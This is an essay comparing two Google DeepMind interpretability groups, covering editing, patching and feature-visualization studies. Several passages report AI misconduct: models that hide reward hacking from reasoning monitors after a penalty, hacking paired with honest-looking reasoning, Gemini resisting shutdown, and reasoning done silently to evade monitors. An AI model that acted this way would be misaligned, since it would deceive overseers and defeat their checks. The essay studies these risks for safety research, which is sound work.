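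Another example is more worrying. The researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms and only then replaced it with "Gold". Those later terms depended on a digit that is missing from the final text, so somebody would have to read the drafts to find it.

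The monitor, which read only the finished text, did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4, even though it had less reasoning to go on. However, many of DiffusionGemma's answers ran over several blocks, and it writes the blocks one after another like an ordinary model. Engels and colleagues warn that their findings depend heavily on how DiffusionGemma works, and that a different design or much more training on final results could make a model's intermediate states far harder to read.

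Other designs may already be in use. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth" to reason outside the usual step-by-step text. Such models generally run the same layers repeatedly before they write a token. Developers could check such a model for the same things the DiffusionGemma tests examined, but the results of those tests give little indication of what they would find.

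### When training changes the reasoning

Readable text can also be misleading. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up reward hacking or by no longer writing about it.

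Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, including Argon. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

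Suppose that there were 1,000 hacks at the start and that their number grew by the same 26%.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,260 |

These counts are only illustrative, because the report measured signs of hacking, not the number of hacks. But they show how badly the model's reasoning could mislead someone who counted words about hacking. Use of those words fell by more than half while hacking increased, and the number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, so a monitor that checked each case could have caught many of them.

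This is a serious loss, because written reasoning is one of the best sources of evidence about what a model is doing. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* found that a language model was much better at spotting reward hacking when it could read another model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. The obvious response is to keep reasoning out of the scoring, and Google says it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

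*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a common training penalty that keeps a model's outputs close to those of its earlier version. The model learned to hack while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty had nothing to do with hacking, but the model may have incurred a smaller penalty by changing only its solution and keeping its usual style of reasoning.

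### What this means for the two groups

The mechanistic team now relies on models' written reasoning more than the team's origins would suggest. The proposal for agentic interpretability left high-stakes questions to inspection of a model's internals, yet the team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown, a plausible sign of dangerous motives, without any such inspection. That was a good choice because the reasoning was informative and an experiment could confirm it. Anthropic similarly treats the reasoning in its own transcripts with caution and checks how changes to the situation affect the model's behaviour.

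The conditions for this approach are getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

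Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without instructions. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the models whose behaviour the mechanistic team has been studying, controls its reasoning better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, Cheng adds, because the test did not yet exist.

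This trend makes tools that read activations more valuable again to the mechanistic team, even though simpler methods often beat them in 2025. An ordinary probe could still detect a known kind of shortcut that a model had stopped mentioning, if researchers had reliable examples of it. The trend also weakens the hope that a deceptive model would give itself away in a long conversation, because a model that can do 40 minutes of a student's work without writing anything down can more easily keep a false story consistent.

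The concept group's hopes depend less on written reasoning. A person can learn a useful chess idea from a model whose account of its own thinking is wrong, as long as the idea leads to better moves. But a person learning about the model itself needs a way to catch fluent but false explanations. Predicting the model's behaviour in new cases is the best check Kim and colleagues offer.

Kim and colleagues compare a model that explains itself to a teacher who knows that success depends on what the student understands, and developers would probably need to train the model for that goal. Rewarding explanations that users liked would encourage convincing ones, whether or not they were true. If developers instead rewarded the model when users accurately predicted its behaviour in separate conversations, false explanations would usually lower its reward. But that reward would cover only the behaviour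 that developers thought to test, and collecting predictions from real people would be slow and expensive.

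## What passed between the groups

The clearest evidence of exchange between the two groups is the 2025 proposal for agentic interpretability, which Kim, Hewitt and Nanda wrote with Noah Fiedel and Oyvind Tafjord, also of Google DeepMind. They draw on both traditions, citing the AlphaZero teaching study for the hope of learning from models and one of Nanda's studies for the detailed analysis of mechanisms. They also say that inspection may suit high-stakes work better, citing a safety paper that Nanda and Conmy had helped write two months earlier.

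Most of the experimental work between the groups involved Tom McGrath, who worked with Kim on both AlphaZero studies and with Nanda on *Copy Suppression*. Kim also lists among her publications *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, whose co-authors include Sebastian Farquhar and Allan Dafoe of the laboratory's safety organisation. That paper is about testing models for dangerous abilities, so it connects Kim to the safety researchers but not to the mechanistic team's methods.

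### Nanda's praise for the chess study

In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda named the AlphaZero teaching study as one of his two favourite examples of interpretability achieving something real. He said Kim "runs one of the other DeepMind interpretability teams" and described the study as very different in style from most mechanistic work. His other example was an Anthropic contest in which teams of researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. Both required people to use what they had learned about a model.

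Nanda said that the grandmasters had learned AlphaZero's concept, but the study could not show this because it had no comparison group. He also warned against overhyping the result. It was the only case he knew of in which people had extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, it had taken a lot of work, and he thought chess was easier than other subjects in many ways.

This is good evidence that the head of the mechanistic team knew and valued the concept group's work, but it doesn't show that his team used it. The team's main projects since then, including the Gemini probes and the experiments on training data, use neither Schut's method for finding concepts nor her method for testing them on people.

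### The safety paper of April 2025

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which Kim and colleagues cited on high-stakes work, sets out Google DeepMind's approach. In the section on interpretability, Shah, Irpan and colleagues classify methods by, among other things, whether they discover concepts or algorithms and whether they need labelled examples. They group probes, steering vectors and SAEs as ways to find concepts. They prefer methods without labels where practical, because these impose fewer of the researchers' preconceptions on the model, but they give priority to labelled methods for monitoring. That priority fits the results the mechanistic team had published the month before.

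The paper covers much of what the concept group studies, but its overview of methods cites none of Kim's work and credits probing and steering to other researchers. It also leaves out models designed to be interpretable from the start, which Shah, Irpan and colleagues consider hard to scale and likely to perform worse. Kim had helped develop a well-known design of this kind, the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts human-chosen concepts and then bases its answer on them.

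The paper describes six uses for interpretability: checking whether a model is aligned, checking whether its stated reasoning is faithful, debugging failures, monitoring, searching for weaknesses, and helping people supervise systems more capable than they are. It does not list teaching people new concepts, although the last use comes close, because a supervisor may need to learn some of what the system knows.

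Shah, Irpan and colleagues did cite one warning from people connected to Kim about how easily interpretability researchers can be misled. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues, including Martin Wattenberg and Adam Pearce, who had both worked with Kim, showed that a neuron can seem to mean different things depending on which collection of text researchers use to interpret it.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

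Two papers that Kim co-wrote in 2023 criticised mechanistic methods directly. The first, *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea that researchers who want to change a fact in a language model should find where the model stores it and edit that place. Peter Hase, then a student researcher at Google, wrote it with Mohit Bansal, Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun.

They located facts by *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. Suppose the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of". In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. They then run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations for one token in a few neighbouring MLP layers. If the probability recovers, those activations carried information about the fact. The tracing effect is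 the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

If the restored probability is 0.462, the effect is 0.461/0.922, or 0.5.

Hase and colleagues edited facts mainly with ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME, had chosen which layer to edit using tracing results averaged across facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing could also guide that choice for individual facts. They took 652 facts for which GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, gave the right answer, and edited each one at several layers. For each edit they calculated a rewrite score, which is the increase in the false answer's probability divided by the largest increase possible. An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 scores 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

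Edits did not tend to work better where the tracing effect was larger, as they should have if the assumption were right. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

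That last comparison makes tracing look a little worse than it is. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much more for tracing to explain, yet tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It did best on an artificial task, closely modeled on the tracing procedure, where the edit had to make the model answer a noisy prompt correctly.

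Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but they found that this is a different question from where an edit will work best. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in others. They tested only simple English facts and two fairly small models, and they think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point. But many researchers had checked claims about where a model stores something by changing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changed. The success of such an edit is weak support for the claim if an edit elsewhere works almost as well.

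### Nanda's answer

Hase and colleagues had targeted Meng's research, not the mechanistic team's, but Nanda took up the puzzle they had found. That November, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) proposed an explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange were working with Nanda in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, so the paper was not a publication of the mechanistic team.

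Makelov and colleagues studied a narrower kind of activation patching, which transfers only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. They showed that this can change the model's answer even when the direction does not represent the property in question.

Suppose a layer computes two numbers. The first depends on which of two prompts the model receives, but it has no effect on later layers. The second can change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. The activations are (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. Patching from A into B along the diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), replaces B's component in that direction with A's. A's component is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.42 times the direction, or about (1, 1). B's activation becomes (0, 1), and the answer changes because the second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces. The patch has used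 a difference that had no effect on the answer to activate a pathway that was inactive for both prompts.

Replacing the whole activation exposes the mistake, because B's activation then becomes (1, 0) and the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues used this check on a task where the model identifies who receives something in a sentence. They compared a suspicious direction inside an MLP with one in the residual stream that they had good reason to trust. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A figure above 100% means the preference reversed.

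| What the researchers patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that is disconnected from later layers, but removing the disconnected part made little difference in the residual stream. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, a result that recalls Kim's 2018 criticism of saliency maps.

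Makelov and colleagues then showed that a ROME edit is close to an intervention along a single direction in the MLP's activations, and they measured the intervention with Hase and colleagues' rewrite score. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, every score fell below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that does not store the fact, by opening a pathway the model does not normally use. They present this as an explanation of what Hase and colleagues had observed.

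This is the best-documented case of an idea passing from one group to the other. Makelov and colleagues cite the finding, adopt its measure and explain the result. Nanda was still using the lesson in 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that a model's knowledge is a little like a database. A ROME edit may leave in place the record that puts the Eiffel Tower in Paris and add so many "Rome" records that they outweigh it. The edited model may then answer "Rome" when someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and asks where Barack Obama was born. Nanda concluded that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, which would leave it easier to recover.

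The mechanistic team also came to doubt causal experiments independently of the concept group. The Chinchilla study had already raised the possibility that later components compensate for an altered one. Another 2023 study, led by McGrath, examined this *self-repair*, and Nanda co-wrote another in 2024. Self-repair causes the opposite mistake to the one caused by Makelov's illusion. A researcher removes an important component, sees little change because a backup has taken over, and concludes that the component did not matter.

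### Pictures that can show anything

Kim's other critical paper of 2023, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues), examined how reliable the pictures produced by *feature visualization* are. Early research on circuits in image networks relied partly on this technique. To find out what a unit responds to, a researcher starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the image to make the unit more active. The result might look like feathers or a dog's face.

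They began by building a network designed to deceive. They trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from feature visualizations, which it did with 99.49% accuracy, and used it to switch between two existing units. In effect, the new unit computes

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where F is the activity of a unit that detects feathers, D is that of a unit that detects doughnuts, and k is a large number. E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a visualization. With k at 100, a photograph that gives F = 8 and D = 0 produces 0 + 8, so the unit responds to feathers. For a visualization, the second term disappears and only the doughnut unit counts. Anyone who visualized the new unit would see a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in every photograph.

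Geirhos and colleagues could make a unit's visualization show any image they chose, including the Mona Lisa. When they altered the visualizations of a whole layer, the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Their second method, which needed no classifier, added units that are inactive for photographs but respond to the unusually strong activity that visualizations cause. With these added, all 512 units in one layer of another network produced nearly identical pictures, and accuracy did not change. A company could in principle use such methods to hide something from an auditor.

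Most networks contain no such trap, so the researchers also tested an ordinary one. They visualized each unit in the final layer, where every unit represents a known class, and fed the pictures back into the network. If a picture of "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. In the first two thirds of the layers, pictures and photographs of the same class produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of unrelated things. The activations became more similar only in the last third.

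Finally, they proved that knowing what makes a unit most and least active is not enough to predict its response to other images, unless researchers already know a great deal about the unit. For example, between 0 and 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ are both smallest at 0 and largest at 1, so a method that finds only these extremes can't tell them apart. But at 0.8, the first equals 0.8 and the second about 0.11.

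The proof rules out a guarantee but leaves room for practical use. A researcher who also looks at photographs that activate the unit has more evidence than the unit's extremes alone. The test on an ordinary network covered only units in the final layer. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion. They thank Schut and Chris Olah for discussions. Olah had developed the visualization method they tested and was later Nanda's boss at Anthropic.

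Makelov and colleagues also cite this paper, and note that the deceptive circuit resembles the illusion they describe. In both cases, the method of investigation activates a path through the network that ordinary inputs do not use. There is less evidence that the paper changed the mechanistic team's practice, but the team also had less to change, because it studies language models and usually interprets a latent by looking at real text that activates it.

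### Common ground outside the laboratory

Asma Ghandeharioun, who worked on the editing study with Kim, later led a project at Google that combined the interests of both groups, published in 2024 as *Patchscopes*. The method takes an activation from one run of a language model and inserts it into another run, where the prompt leads the model to put the activation's contents into words. For example, the second prompt may repeat each of several words, as in "cat → cat", so that the model continues the pattern by naming what the inserted activation represents. *Patchscopes* uses patching, a mechanistic technique, to get an answer in words, which is closer to what the concept group wants. But the researchers belonged to neither group, and a method that suits both is not evidence that either borrowed from the other.

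In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a workshop on "actionable" interpretability, meaning research that helps people decide or do something. Kim (2025) gave the first invited talk, *Agentic Interpretability and Neologism*. According to the ICML programme, a talk on using probes to detect high-stakes conversations followed half an hour later. The organisers evidently thought these subjects belonged together, as the first poster session also included both probes for deception and interventions on human concepts (Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, 2025).

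*Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper by Orgad, Barez and colleagues that grew partly out of the workshop, proposes judging research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well it tests whether the action works. It reports that reviewers flagged more than a fifth of the workshop's submissions as not actionable enough. It lists the AlphaZero teaching study among the examples that do well on both criteria, and cites Nanda and colleagues among those calling for results beyond understanding itself. Outsiders could therefore use work from both groups to support the same argument, whether or not the groups had influenced each other.

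The groups also draw on a common benchmark, AxBench. Hewitt and colleagues took five of their test concepts for new words from it. Orgad and colleagues cite it for the finding that prompting and fine-tuning often steer language models better than interpretability methods do. Smith and colleagues had given similar results as one reason for cutting back on SAEs.

### Similar conclusions, separate causes

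By 2025 the mechanistic team was using directions trained from labelled examples, as Kim had done since 2017. It did so because ordinary probes had beaten its SAE probes at detecting harmful requests, rather than because it had adopted the concept group's view. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as a very old technique that predates mechanistic interpretability. He compared them to linear regression and treated finding the direction as an ordinary data science problem.

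Nanda also wanted practical tests because of his own experience. He described an earlier study in which he started with a hypothesis about what a small network was doing and found what looked like strong evidence for it. Later researchers showed that the hypothesis was partly wrong. After that, he put more trust in research that succeeds at a real task, such as finding a hidden goal faster than people without the same tool. In 2017, Kim and Doshi-Velez had argued for testing explanations on real tasks, and Nanda's admiration for the chess study may have strengthened his view, but the change can be explained without either.

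Kim's publications include a 2019 method for automatically finding the concepts behind an image classifier's predictions, although researchers often associate the discovery of unlabelled concepts with SAEs. A 2022 paper on Kim's list warns that many existing methods can't reveal a misleading pattern in the data unless researchers already suspect it. The mechanistic team's SAE later revealed a pattern the team hadn't suspected, the question marks in the harmless requests. Nothing suggests that the team was responding to Kim's paper.

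The groups also use similar metaphors. Kim summarises a 2022 study of artificial agents as treating neural networks like "a new species in the wild", and Nanda calls mechanistic interpretability the biology of AI. Biology is an obvious comparison for systems that people train but do not design in detail, so the two groups could easily have arrived at it separately.

### What did not cross

The mechanistic team does not appear to have run anything like the grandmaster study. Nanda said in 2025 that he knew of no other example of extracting superhuman knowledge, which implies that his own team had not produced one. People did rate how readable the team's SAE latents were, but this did not test whether they could learn something from an explanation and then solve new problems. In the team's more recent work on Gemini, language models did much of the judging.

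There are practical reasons for this. A team that gives itself two weeks to find out whether an idea is promising doesn't have time to recruit grandmasters first. It also has less reason to recruit them, because a probe that detects an attack is useful even if nobody learns anything from it.

The concept-based researchers did not use the mechanistic team's main tools either. Schut and colleagues could not have used Gemma Scope, because they studied AlphaZero, which is not a language model, and the first version of their study appeared in 2023, before those SAEs existed. The neologism researchers had more choice, because they worked on Gemma models, the family for which their colleagues had built the SAEs, but they trained their new words without the SAEs.
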